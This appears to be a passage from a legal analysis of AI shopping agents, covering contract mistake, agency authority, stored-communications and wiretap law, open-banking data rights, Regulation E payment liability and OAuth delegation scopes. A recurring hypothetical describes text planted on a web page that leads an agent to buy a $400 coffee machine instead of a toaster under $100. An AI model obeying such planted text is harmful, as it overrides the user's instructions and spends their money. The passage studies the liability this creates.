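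Other statutes consider whether a person intended the transaction or could have reviewed it. A Maryland rule, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, can free consumers from messages they did not intend if the system gave them no reasonable way to catch the error. The rule covers contracts about software and digital information, so it would not apply to ordinary goods such as a toaster. Zambia's 2009 law, available from ICT Policy Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (2009), protects a party dealing with an electronic agent unless a human representing that party could have reviewed the terms beforehand. An ordinary checkout page probably counts as a chance to review, even if the user never looks at it.

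### Mistakes between machines

The best-known case on mistakes in automated contracts comes from Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017, an error in Quoine's systems cut off its normal price information, and B2C2's software sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of four judges on the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine was liable.

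Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knows of the mistake. Software cannot have this kind of knowledge, so the judges considered what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the relevant period ran from the programming until the contract was formed. The test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had acted to exploit that.

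B2C2's programmer had chosen a very high default price in case market data ran out, but the majority did not find that the programmer had the necessary knowledge. The platform had placed the traders' orders automatically when it closed out their positions. Asia Law Network reports that the majority also found the traders were mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about a term of the contract.

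This reasoning depends on software that always gives the same output for the same input, so that a programmer can foresee what it will do. AI agents are less predictable. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. With a shopping agent, the developer who built the model knows nothing about the user's order, and the user had no part in programming the model.

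US law gives a mistaken buyer more grounds to cancel. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a buyer may be able to cancel if the seller had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect on the exchange, and the buyer must not have borne the risk of it. Sellers will argue that people who use an AI agent despite warnings about errors have accepted that risk.

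### The $400 coffee machine

In case 4, the user asked for a toaster under $100, but the AI agent read a planted text and bought a $400 coffee machine. The agent had no actual authority to do this, because buying a coffee machine is neither necessary nor incidental to buying a toaster, and the planted text did not come from the user. A human assistant who honestly believed a note forged in the boss's name would also have lacked actual authority.

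The shop has a better argument from appearances. It received an order for one household appliance from a signed-in account with a saved card. If it knew an AI agent was shopping, it could point out that the user had let the agent into the account and that nothing about the order looked unusual. The shop couldn't see the user's limit, just as the singers couldn't see Edison's payment terms. The argument is weaker if the planted text was in a review on the shop's own website and the shop had ignored complaints about it. A seller that planted the text itself couldn't reasonably believe that the user wanted the appliance.

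On the tool view, the shop may not need to prove apparent authority. If the purchase resulted from a malfunction, DeMott's rule attributes it to the user, who is then a party to a contract they never wanted. The user must find a ground for canceling it or pay $400. The result is harsh because the user gave a clear instruction, and their only mistake, if any, was trusting the product.

The user can reply that the AI agent became someone else's tool rather than malfunctioning. If a burglar typed an order on the user's typewriter, nobody would say that the user had placed it. The person who planted the text used the AI agent similarly, though remotely and without breaking in. UETA's drafters did not consider planted text or today's AI models, but they received one memorandum proposing defenses for malfunction, hijacking and lack of authority, according to *The Load Bearing Word*, a newsletter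 from the company TinyFish. The Act does not list these defenses, so the user would have to rely on the general law of fraud, mistake and attribution.

The burglar comparison is persuasive when an outsider takes over the AI agent completely. It is weaker when an advertisement leads the agent to choose a worse toaster, since people also fall for advertisements. Courts would need a way to tell the two apart, and buying an entirely different product at four times the price limit is a good sign of a takeover.

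What the user does after the machine arrives also matters. Returning it promptly is evidence against ratification. If the user knows how the order came about and still makes coffee with the machine every morning, that would probably ratify the purchase, and the user would owe the full $400. Leaving it in its box for a month without telling the shop is also risky, because silence can suggest consent.

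Section 10 of UETA probably doesn't let the user cancel, since the user made no error in dealing with the shop's software. The Quoine test would help if the seller had planted the text, because that seller would have meant to exploit AI agents' mistakes. Even then, the user would have to show a mistake about a term of the contract, and the page clearly stated the price and product. A fraud claim against that seller would be simpler. Against an innocent shop, the user would need to prove that the shop had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable, which is difficult for a machine sold at its normal price. A returns policy may be more useful than any of these rules, and separate laws on bank payments may affect who bears the loss.

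The provider's position depends most on which view a court takes.

| View | Does the purchase bind the user? | What can the user claim from the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent as the user's tool | Probably, if the purchase counts as a malfunction; less clearly if it counts as a hijacking | Whatever the provider's terms, negligence law or consumer law allows |
| Provider as legal agent | Only if the shop reasonably relied on appearances or the user ratified | Compensation for exceeding authority or failing to take care, subject to valid limits in the terms |
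| AI agent as if it were a legal agent | Only if the shop reasonably relied on appearances or the user ratified | Nothing automatically, because a separate rule would have to make the provider pay |

If the provider is a legal agent, section 8.08 requires it to use the care that similar legal agents normally use, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Planted text is a known danger, so a provider that let its AI agent spend $400 without confirmation might have trouble showing it took enough care. Section 8.09 may help the user even if the provider was careful, because it requires legal agents to stay within their actual authority. If the purchase doesn't bind the user, the shop may have its own claim against the provider under section 6.10 for acting without authority.

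On this point the provider view produces a better result than the tool view. The shop can rely on an ordinary-looking order, while the user can recover the loss from the company that designed the safeguards. But few users would try this over a $400 coffee machine, because they would first have to convince a court that the provider had agreed to act as a legal agent, and then get past the liability cap in its terms.

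## Laws on messages, digital estates and bank accounts that rank the permissions

US laws on stored messages, digital estates, bank data and electronic payments specify whose permission counts, so courts don't have to infer it from a phrase such as "without authorization". But they give priority to different people. None of these laws mentions AI agents, so courts will have to decide whether words such as "user", "agent" and "person" cover the software or the company behind it.

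### Permission to read an inbox

The Stored Communications Act protects messages that email and voicemail companies hold for their customers. Congress passed it in 1986, the year it extended the CFAA to private computers, and the two laws define similar offenses. Section 2701(a), in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, makes it a crime to intentionally access a communications service's facility without authorization, or to exceed an authorization, and so obtain a stored message. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage. According to the Department of Justice's *Unlawful Access to Stored Communications*, the section was aimed at "computer hackers" and corporate spies.

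The CFAA doesn't specify who can give authorization, but section 2701(c) does. The company that provides the service can authorize access, and so can a user, "with respect to a communication of or intended for that user". Either authorization is enough. Suppose the user in case 2 sends an AI agent to find an old toaster receipt in their email account, and the email company has told the agent's provider to stay out. The provider doesn't commit this offense, because the user has allowed it to read the user's own mail. The result is the same for a cloud agent.

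The email company could still sue under the CFAA, which covers the same servers, and rely on Power Ventures. The agent's provider might answer that Congress treated a user's permission as sufficient in a statute about the same kind of intrusion, passed in the same year. The company could reply that Congress knew how to give users that power and left it out of the CFAA. Courts often reason this way when two statutes differ, but Reinhardt's principle that doubts about a criminal statute favor the defendant supports the provider.

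Robert Konop, a pilot at Hawaiian Airlines, ran a password-protected website that criticized the airline, and its terms barred managers. A vice president got in by using the names of two pilots on Konop's approved list, with their permission. In Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that pilots on the list had to have used the site to count as "users" who could authorize others. The reasoning implies that a pilot who had used it could have let the vice president in, even though Konop had forbidden it.

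The user can authorize access only to messages sent by or intended for that user. Someone who connects an AI agent to a mailbox shared with colleagues may expose messages meant only for the colleagues, which that person can't authorize the agent to access. The employer that runs the mailbox might be able to authorize this if it counts as the service provider.

Section 2702 instead applies when the email company itself hands over messages. The company may give them to a recipient or "an agent of such addressee", or to anyone else with the consent of the sender or a recipient. It may therefore let an AI agent in through a programming interface if its customer has agreed, whether or not the agent's provider is the customer's legal agent. But the section only permits disclosure, so a customer can't use it to force a company to open its interface.

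### The people who wrote the messages

Other people write most of the messages in an inbox, but the Act doesn't let them stop the recipient from sharing those messages. If a woman emails her brother about a medical diagnosis, he can let an AI agent read the email without asking her. The law has long treated letters similarly, generally letting the recipient show them to a friend.

But the comparison understates what the sender loses. A friend who reads one letter will forget much of it, while an AI agent looking for a receipt may open dozens of unrelated messages and send them to its provider, which may keep copies. The sender has no contract with that provider and probably doesn't know it exists.

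Another part of section 2702 may give the sender some protection. It bars companies that store or process messages for the public from disclosing their contents unless an exception applies. An AI provider that only processes its customers' messages could be such a company. But the rule covers a processing service only if the service is not authorized to access the contents to provide anything other than storage or processing. A provider whose terms let it use messages to develop other products might therefore fall outside the rule. If courts read the text this way, such a provider will owe senders less than one that claims no such right.

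This Act protects data that isn't a message even less. If a customer once sent a relative a gift, the relative's address is part of the shop's records, and section 2702 restricts disclosure of such records only when they go to the government. The relative would have to rely on general privacy law, which often regulates how companies handle data more than a customer's decision to share it.

### Live conversations

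Separate laws cover recording a conversation as it happens, and they may require the other participants' permission. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is enough unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. In Konop's case, the Ninth Circuit held that interception means acquiring a message during transmission. An AI agent that reads yesterday's email is therefore not intercepting it, but an agent that transcribes a video call may be intercepting the call.

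California requires everyone's consent. Section 631 of its Penal Code covers reading a message in transit, and section 632 covers recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains that a participant listening to their own conversation doesn't count as eavesdropping. Courts disagree about a software company that listens on a participant's behalf. Some treat it as an extension of the participant, like a tape recorder, while others treat it as a third party if it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes.

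The extension test comes from Graham v. Noom, the 2021 decision that Wu cites. A vendor's software recorded what visitors did on the website of Noom, a weight-loss company. The court held that the vendor was "simply acting as an extension" of Noom. In 2023, the court in Javier v. Assurance IQ adopted the capability test instead. Under that test, it doesn't matter whether the vendor ever used the data, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

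In Ambriz v. Google, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the stricter capability test to AI. Misael Ambriz accused Google of wiretapping after calling Verizon's customer service, which used Google's software to process calls. The court dismissed the first complaint in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* but allowed Ambriz to amend it. In February 2025, it let the amended claim proceed. ZwillGen reports that the court rejected all four of Google's defenses to the section 631 claim, including that Google was not an unauthorized third party. In August 2025, another judge in the same district adopted the capability test in a case about an AI assistant that took pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

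These rulings let the claims proceed but didn't decide whether the companies had broken the law. Plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury, though only in federal court. In Popa v. Microsoft, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim over software that tracked visitors to a pet-supply website, because the tracking had not captured anything embarrassing or otherwise private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) expects defendants to argue that the ability to misuse data isn't enough to meet that standard. It predicts the end of the capability test if the court sees no meaningful difference between such tracking and the transcription of calls. They do differ, because a call about an unpaid phone bill reveals more than a search for dog food. Holland & Knight (May 2026) still considered the early rulings a foothold for wiretap claims.

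In all these cases, the software worked for the business, whereas a shopping agent works for the customer. Suppose the agent opens a support chat to ask a shop employee whether a toaster's slots fit bagels, and the agent provider's servers receive the replies as they arrive. The user's consent is enough under federal law, but in California the employee may also have to consent under the capability test. Introducing itself as software and naming the company receiving the chat would reduce the agent's risk of lacking that consent, because a court might infer it if the employee kept talking after the notice.

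The capability test is reasonable because people in a conversation can't check what a vendor does with it later. But it exposes a careful vendor to liability for something it never did. The extension test avoids that by requiring misuse, though the vendor usually holds the evidence. A compromise would be to treat the vendor as an extension only if its contract and its system both prevented it from reusing the conversation.

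All-party consent could give a platform a veto that the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon under the CFAA. A shop is a party to its exchanges with customers, so it might argue that it never agreed to let an agent's provider read its half. The provider would reply that its agent takes a screenshot after the page has arrived, when nothing is in transit. It could add that the shop chose to send the page to a customer who is free to show it to others. The shop's argument is untested, and courts may be reluctant to let shops use a privacy law to exclude software.

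### Wills, powers of attorney and account settings

When people die or become unable to manage their affairs, someone else may need access to their accounts. Platforms used to refuse, often citing terms that limited each account to one person, and they also feared breaking the Stored Communications Act. The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act is a model law that ranks the competing instructions, and most US states have adopted a version of it. Illinois did so in 2016 and amended its criminal code to match, according to LegiScan's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (2015)* (2016).

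The *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, which the Rhode Island General Assembly considered as a bill in 2019, ranks the user's choice in an online tool first. Another Rhode Island bill for the act defines an online tool as a service that lets the user give directions about disclosure "in an agreement distinct from the terms-of-service agreement". Google's Inactive Account Manager, which lets people choose who receives their data after a long absence, is an example. The user's choice takes priority over a will or power of attorney if the tool lets the user change it at any time.

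If the user hasn't used such a tool, a direction in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record comes next. The platform's terms apply only if the user has left no direction. For example, suppose the terms allow only the account holder to see an account, but a parent's power of attorney gives a daughter access to it. The power of attorney prevails because the parent specifically chose to give her access, and probably accepted the platform's clause along with everything else on a sign-up page.

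This is close to the opposite of Graber's rule in Power Ventures, under which the platform's objection overrides the user's permission. The act goes further by treating a fiduciary who stays within their duties as an "authorized user" under computer-fraud and unauthorized-access laws. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act for another person, such as an executor, guardian or trustee. States can't amend the CFAA, so this wording doesn't bind a federal court interpreting the CFAA. But a court could reasonably look to state law to decide who may act for an account holder.

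In return, platforms won the right to choose whether the fiduciary gets full access to the account, partial access, or just a copy of its contents. They may also charge a reasonable fee and, in some circumstances, ask for a court order. A fiduciary acting under a power of attorney also needs the user's express permission to read messages, although a list of who wrote and when is easier to obtain. The daughter might therefore have authority over the account but receive only a downloaded file, which would be of little use for buying a toaster.

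An AI agent doesn't fit the act's list of fiduciaries. The list includes an "agent", but this means a person appointed under a power of attorney. A user could in theory appoint the AI agent's provider, though few providers would want the resulting duties. More realistically, the daughter would use an AI agent as a tool while managing her parent's accounts, and she would remain the authorized user.

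Two provisions limit this arrangement. The fiduciary is still bound by the platform's terms, except where the user's direction overrides them. A direction letting the daughter see the account doesn't clearly override a rule against automated software, because it covers who gets access but not how. The fiduciary's authority also "may not be used to impersonate the user". An AI agent that signed in with the parent's password and presented itself as an ordinary customer could break that rule, even if the daughter was entitled to the information.

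The ranking could suit AI agents better than the rest of the act does. A platform could let users choose which AI agents may enter their accounts, and the law could give that choice priority over a general ban in the platform's terms of service. The objection is that an executor usually needs to collect information once, while a shopping agent may place orders every week, and a platform has a stronger interest in repeated use of its systems than in whether an executor receives a copy of some files.

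### Who may request bank data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, gives consumers a right to their own financial data, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It defines a "consumer" as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual", according to Saul Ewing's *Open Call*, so a request from any of these representatives counts as the consumer's own. Section 1033 goes further than the Stored Communications Act because it requires the bank to provide the data rather than only allowing it to.

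The CFPB's 2024 rule required companies whose apps collect bank data to explain what they wanted and get the consumer's express consent. They could collect, use and keep only what they reasonably needed for the service the consumer had requested. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*, the permission lasted no more than a year without renewal, and other uses of the data needed separate consent. A bank could refuse access because of a specific security risk, but not just to keep out a competitor.

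This rule covers data about credit cards and certain bank accounts. If it also applied to shops, the platform's objection in case 2 would be much weaker, but the rule still wouldn't cover the toaster purchase. It requires banks to share information that a company can use to start a payment, but leaves the payment itself to other laws. An AI agent could use the rule to check whether its user can afford a toaster, but would need permission from somewhere else to buy it.

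Banks challenged the rule immediately. In May 2025, the CFPB, under new leadership, asked a federal court in Kentucky to strike down its own rule. On July 29, it asked for a pause instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. The following month, it asked the public for comments on rewriting the rule. The court has since barred the CFPB from enforcing the existing rule, finding that the bureau had probably exceeded its authority. An appeal is on hold while the bureau prepares a replacement.

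That replacement reached the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), but the bureau had not yet published the text. In *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, PYMNTS expected a fight over whether banks could charge for access, which the 2024 rule generally prohibits. The 2024 rule remains on the books, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that state officials might try to enforce it, because the court's order binds only the CFPB.

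The most important dispute for AI agents is over the word "representative". According to Greenberg Traurig, the CFPB has asked whether it should cover only people with a fiduciary duty. Banks can argue that it should, because the word is listed with "agent" and "trustee", and agents and trustees both owe fiduciary duties. Under this reading, "representative" would still serve a purpose by covering executors and guardians. Supporters of a broader reading can point out that Congress wanted people to be able to use their data, and that people who use budgeting apps rarely hire a trustee to run them.

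Under the narrow reading, only fiduciaries could request bank data, so an AI provider whose terms deny that it is its customers' legal agent could shut itself out. To get access, a provider would have to accept a duty of loyalty, which seems fair for software that sees someone's entire spending history. But smaller companies might be unable to bear the legal risk, leaving customers with fewer services to choose from.

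Legislators have proposed other rules. A New York bill would extend the right to all consumer financial products and to small businesses, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would protect screen scraping, in which a customer gives a company their banking password and the company signs in as the customer. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that banks could refuse this access only if the customer had opted out. The customer's permission would therefore override the bank's objection for a method that closely resembles a cloud agent's. The company would still hold the customer's password, which is the riskiest part of the method.

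### Europe adds a regulator's permission

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires banks to let a licensed company read account information or start payments with the customer's permission, even if the company has no contract with the bank. The bank can block the company only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access, and it has to report the block to the regulator.

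This moves the decision about trust from the bank to a public authority. The customer decides whether to use a service, and the regulator decides whether the company offering it is fit to handle accounts. Amazon's argument that customers can't judge a provider's security is weaker under this system, because someone other than a competitor has checked the provider. An AI company would have to get a license or work through a company that already has one. An unlicensed agent that clicks through a bank's website in the user's browser doesn't have the same right of access.

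When a customer lets a payment company read their bank statement, the company also sees the names of people who sent the customer money or received it, and who never agreed to this. In guidance from 2020, the European Data Protection Board called these people "silent parties". The board accepted that the company can process their data without asking them, to provide the service its customer requested, but generally can't reuse it for something else. This seems a sensible model for AI agents that read inboxes or order histories. It would be impractical to ask everyone named in an account for permission, but rules could still limit what the provider does with their data.

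The directive covers payment accounts, not shops, so it doesn't give the user in case 2 a right to use an agent in an online store. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The Treasury has held a consultation on agentic payments, according to Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes.

### When a payment counts as unauthorized

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the CFPB's Regulation E limit consumers' losses from unauthorized payments out of their bank accounts, including debit card payments. Someone who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. After that, the limit is generally $500, provided the consumer reports the payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. A consumer who waits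 longer can lose everything a thief takes after the 60 days, if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented it.

The consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes the PIN on a debit card. If no card was lost or stolen and the consumer reports an unauthorized payment within the 60 days, the consumer owes nothing. The result for the $400 coffee machine in case 4 therefore depends almost entirely on whether the payment was unauthorized.

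The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a payment as unauthorized only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. However, payments by someone to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device (the card, code or other means of reaching the account) are not unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

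The official comments apply this rule to a family member or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed. If a mother gives her son her debit card to buy a $100 bicycle helmet and he buys a $400 game console, she is fully liable to the bank. She chose to hand over the card, and the bank couldn't have known about her limit. Agency law might still let her avoid being bound by the purchase, but Regulation E keeps the bank out of that dispute.

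Once a user has given an agent an access device, the user's private instructions therefore carry little weight. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, and the user has to notify the bank. That might not be simple, because a purchase through a saved card looks the same whether the user or the software clicked the button. In practice, the bank may have to replace the card.

### Is software a "person"?

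Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a company or government agency, so software doesn't qualify. The first requirement for an unauthorized payment is that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If only the user and a piece of software were involved, the user can't claim that the payment was unauthorized. Even if the exception for people who were given a card doesn't apply to an AI agent, the bank wouldn't have to refund the user, because the first requirement isn't met.

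The user does better by identifying another person behind the software, who could be the provider or whoever planted the text. The result depends on which of them it is.

| Who initiated the $400 payment | Result if the user paid by debit card |
|---|---|
| The user, through the AI agent | Not unauthorized, so the user has no refund right under this rule |
| The provider, after the user gave it the means of payment | Not unauthorized unless the user had already told the bank to stop accepting the provider's payments |
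| The provider, without the user having given it the means of payment | Unauthorized if the user received no benefit |
| The person who planted the text | Unauthorized if the user received no benefit and had not given that person the means of payment |

A cloud agent fits the second row fairly well if the user typed a card number into it, or a password for an account with a saved card. A local agent is harder to classify because it works in a session where the shop already has the card details, so the provider may never receive them. The bank could argue that "other means of access" is broad enough to include a signed-in session. If courts agree, it makes little difference whether the agent is local or in the cloud. If they don't, the user has a better chance of a refund with a local agent.

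The user is most sympathetic in the last row, because only the attacker wanted the purchase. Under the official comments, a payment is unauthorized if someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. This attacker never obtained the device, but wrote a sentence on a web page, and software that already had access to the card acted on it. To find the payment unauthorized, a court would have to treat steering the software as initiating the payment. That would reasonably extend the rule beyond what the comment describes, since the attacker used the card as effectively as a thief would.

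The user also has to show that they received no benefit. If the coffee machine arrives at their home, the bank will say that they got something worth $400. Returning the machine would help their case. If the attacker had sent it to a different address, this problem would not arise.

Practitioners disagree about who will pay for an agent's mistakes. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that a payment is presumed authorized if the consumer gave the agent credentials, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) similarly warns that consumers may have to pay. The association represents retail banks and so has an interest in that reading, but it presents the result as a gap in consumer protection. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that banks will unknowingly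 take on the risk of agents' errors.

The first prediction is more likely for case 4. The user chose the agent and gave it access to a means of payment, and such a user is liable in the regulation's closest example. The argument for making the bank pay is strongest when an attacker takes over the agent, because the consumer didn't know the attacker or choose to trust them, unlike the family member in the regulation's example. The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents, and Chargeflow still found none from the CFPB in November.

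European law starts instead with whether the payer consented to the payment. The bank can't prove consent just by showing that someone used the card or password. Many online payments also require the payer to approve the amount and the recipient, for example in a banking app, although banks can skip this step for some low-risk payments. A prompt for €400 would alert a user who had asked for a toaster under €100. A user who approved the prompt without reading it would find it hard to deny consent. The prompt would offer little protection if the AI agent could approve it for the user.

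### Credit cards and new ways to pay

If the saved card was a credit card, the US Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z apply instead. They treat a payment as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the user can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A credit card user who refuses the coffee machine at the door is therefore in a better position than a debit card user whose agent made the same mistake.

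Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard promise that cardholders won't pay anything for unauthorized transactions. That promise goes further than federal law but may not solve this problem, because a bank can still say that the user authorized the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that banks, shops and AI developers could agree on private rules for agents' payments, as the card networks did for cards. Such rules could assign the loss without anyone having to decide whether software is a person. But users would have no vote on the rules unless consumer groups took part.

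A provider that offers its own payment service may take on more responsibility than one that uses the customer's card. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a company can count as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. An AI company that gave users a payment code for its agent could therefore owe them some of a bank's duties, including investigating errors.

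The agent could also choose the payment method. The Consumer Bankers Association expects agents to send some payments through newer systems, such as stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. These may cost less than cards but lack their protections. An agent told to find the cheapest toaster might save its user two dollars by paying this way, but leave them with no bank to contact if the wrong item arrives.

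## How technical scopes express delegated permission

When a mother lends her son a debit card for a $100 helmet, the bank can't know her limit. Software can send such a limit with a request, so a shop or bank can check it before accepting an order. The limit is called a scope, and the most widely used standard for granting one is OAuth 2.0.

### From request to token

OAuth lets a person give an outside program limited use of an account without giving it the password. The standard, Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, uses the example of a printing service that needs photos a customer keeps on another website. If a shop supported OAuth, a user could let an AI agent read past orders in much the same way:

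1. The agent's provider registers with the shop and receives an identifier.
2. The agent sends the user's browser to the shop's authorization page, along with the identifier and the scope it wants, such as "read orders".
3. The user signs in on the shop's own page, so the agent never receives the password. A consent screen shows what the agent has asked for, and the user accepts or refuses.
4. If the user accepts, the shop sends the browser back to the agent with a code that works only once and should expire within ten minutes.
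5. The provider sends the shop this code with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token.
6. The agent attaches the token to each request. The shop checks that the token is still valid and covers that request.

The one-time code keeps the token out of the user's browser, where other software might copy it.

Access tokens usually expire quickly, and the one in Hardt's example lasts an hour. The shop can issue a refresh token, which the provider exchanges for new access tokens with the same or narrower scope. This lets an agent keep working for weeks while the user is away.

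The user can withdraw one program's permission without changing the password or cutting off other programs, typically on a settings page that lists connected apps. How quickly this takes effect depends on the token. If the token is only a reference that the shop looks up each time, the shop can refuse the next request. Other tokens contain the permission and a signature, and a server that checks only the signature will accept them until they expire. Revocation in OAuth takes effect when the platform's computers stop accepting the token, whether or not the agent knows, whereas in agency law it takes effect when the legal agent has notice of it.

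### The platform writes the list

A scope is a list of words, and the platform that issues the token decides which words are available. If a shop offers "read orders" and "place orders", its customers can't grant permission to place a single order under $100. If it offers only "orders", they have to grant full access to orders or none.

The platform can grant less than the agent requested, because of its own policy or the user's instructions, but it must tell the agent what it granted. If nothing is granted, the agent receives the same "access_denied" error whether the user or the platform refused.

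Courts disagreed about whether a platform's objection defeats a user's permission, but under OAuth it does, because the agent gets no token unless the platform issues one. The user's permission is normally necessary too, although Hardt allows the platform to establish approval "via other means" than asking the user. The platform can also end access for all of a provider's customers by disabling the provider's registration, while each customer can withdraw only their own permission. This is close to Graber's rule in Power Ventures, except that software enforces it in advance.

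Zhang and Xu distinguish a user's right to delegate from access through a programming interface. The right they describe would cover whatever the user can already do in the account, within limits the user sets, whereas a scope covers only what the platform has chosen to list.

### What a signed-in browser gives away

OAuth was designed to replace password sharing. As Hardt explains, a program that has the user's password has to store it, and gets much broader access than it needs. The user can't shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all the others. A thief who breaks into any of these programs gets the password and everything it protects.

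An agent in a signed-in browser doesn't need to store the user's password, but it has the same broad access as an agent that does. An agent sent to buy a toaster could also change the delivery address, read five years of orders or close the account, unless the shop asks for the password again. The user can tell the agent not to do these things, and the agent's provider can build in limits, but the shop doesn't know about either. Signing out of the shop stops the agent, but it also signs the user out in that browser.

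Browser access works in any shop, without the shop having to build anything. In case 2, where the platform forbids AI agents, it may be the only route left. The route with the best limits requires the platform's cooperation, and the platform is the company most likely to refuse. A shop's complaint that agents have full access to accounts is therefore less persuasive if the shop has never offered them narrower access.

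### Acting as the user or for the user

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways a program can act for a user, impersonation and delegation. A program that impersonates a user has the user's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable" from the user there, so a platform that accepts its token does not learn that someone else is acting. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the platform can see both the user and the program.

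Impersonation in this sense can be honest, and a platform can limit it to certain actions or a short period. But a local agent in a signed-in browser impersonates its user without those limits, especially if, like Comet's agent, it doesn't identify itself.

Token exchange can record delegation when one program passes work to another. Suppose a shopping agent hands the payment to a second agent. It sends the authorization server a token for the user and a token for the payment agent, and asks for a new token, which can name the user as the "subject" and the payment agent as the "actor". If a third agent takes over, its token can list the payment agent as an earlier actor, and the list can grow with each further handoff.

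This record has limited use for security. Under the standard, the service at the end of the chain must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only, so the service shouldn't refuse a request because an agent it distrusts handled the task earlier. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties.

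*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards record delegation inconsistently. The draft, an individual proposal, would keep three identities separate in the token: the registered software, the user who gave permission and the actor using that permission. For a shopping agent, those might be the provider's app, the customer and the particular agent that places the order. Because a provider may run thousands of agents under one registration, the separation would help identify which one made a mistake.

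### Permissions with an amount and a payee

A single-word scope can't express a permission such as paying 45 euros to a particular merchant. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) replaces the word with a set of fields. Its payment example includes the type of permission, the allowed actions, the amount, the currency, and the payee's name and account. The server asks the user to approve these details, then issues a token tied to them.

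The platform defines the types of permission an agent can request and the fields each type can contain. Its server must reject any unrecognized type and any field that doesn't belong to the type requested, so an agent can't add types or fields of its own.

A developer can also request too much by accident. If one form lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data, the program gets all four combinations. To read contacts and change only photos, it has to submit two forms.

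Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that software has no standard way to look up what details each type of permission requires, and proposes one. Developers currently have to work this out with the platform in advance, which is manageable for a budgeting app that connects to a few banks, but much less so for an agent that may encounter a new shop every day.

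### A credential the user signs

In OAuth, the platform issues the permission. South and colleagues would have the user issue and sign it. Their proposed credential links three tokens:

- The user's ID token shows who the user is. An identity provider, such as Google, issues and signs it, as it does for ordinary logins.
- The agent-ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user, or the agent's provider in the background, registers the agent with the identity provider so that others can look it up.
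- The delegation token authorizes that agent to act for that user. The user signs it. It refers to the other two tokens and can set out the scope, the expiry time, a place to check for revocation and a summary of the agent's goal.

A website that receives the credential can check the signature, confirm that both identities are genuine and compare the agent's request with the scope, but it can't determine whether the agent has understood the user. It also has to trust the identity provider, which could track where people's agents go.

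Wu's errand test has a weakness in that the platform never sees the user's instruction, and the summary of the goal would help with this. A shop could see that an agent had been sent to replace a toaster, and could then ask why it was downloading the whole order history. But a provider that wanted the history for itself could write a summary as vague as "help with shopping".

The credential wouldn't change who wins in case 2. It would prove that the user had given permission, which nobody disputes there, and the shop could still turn the agent away after verifying every signature.

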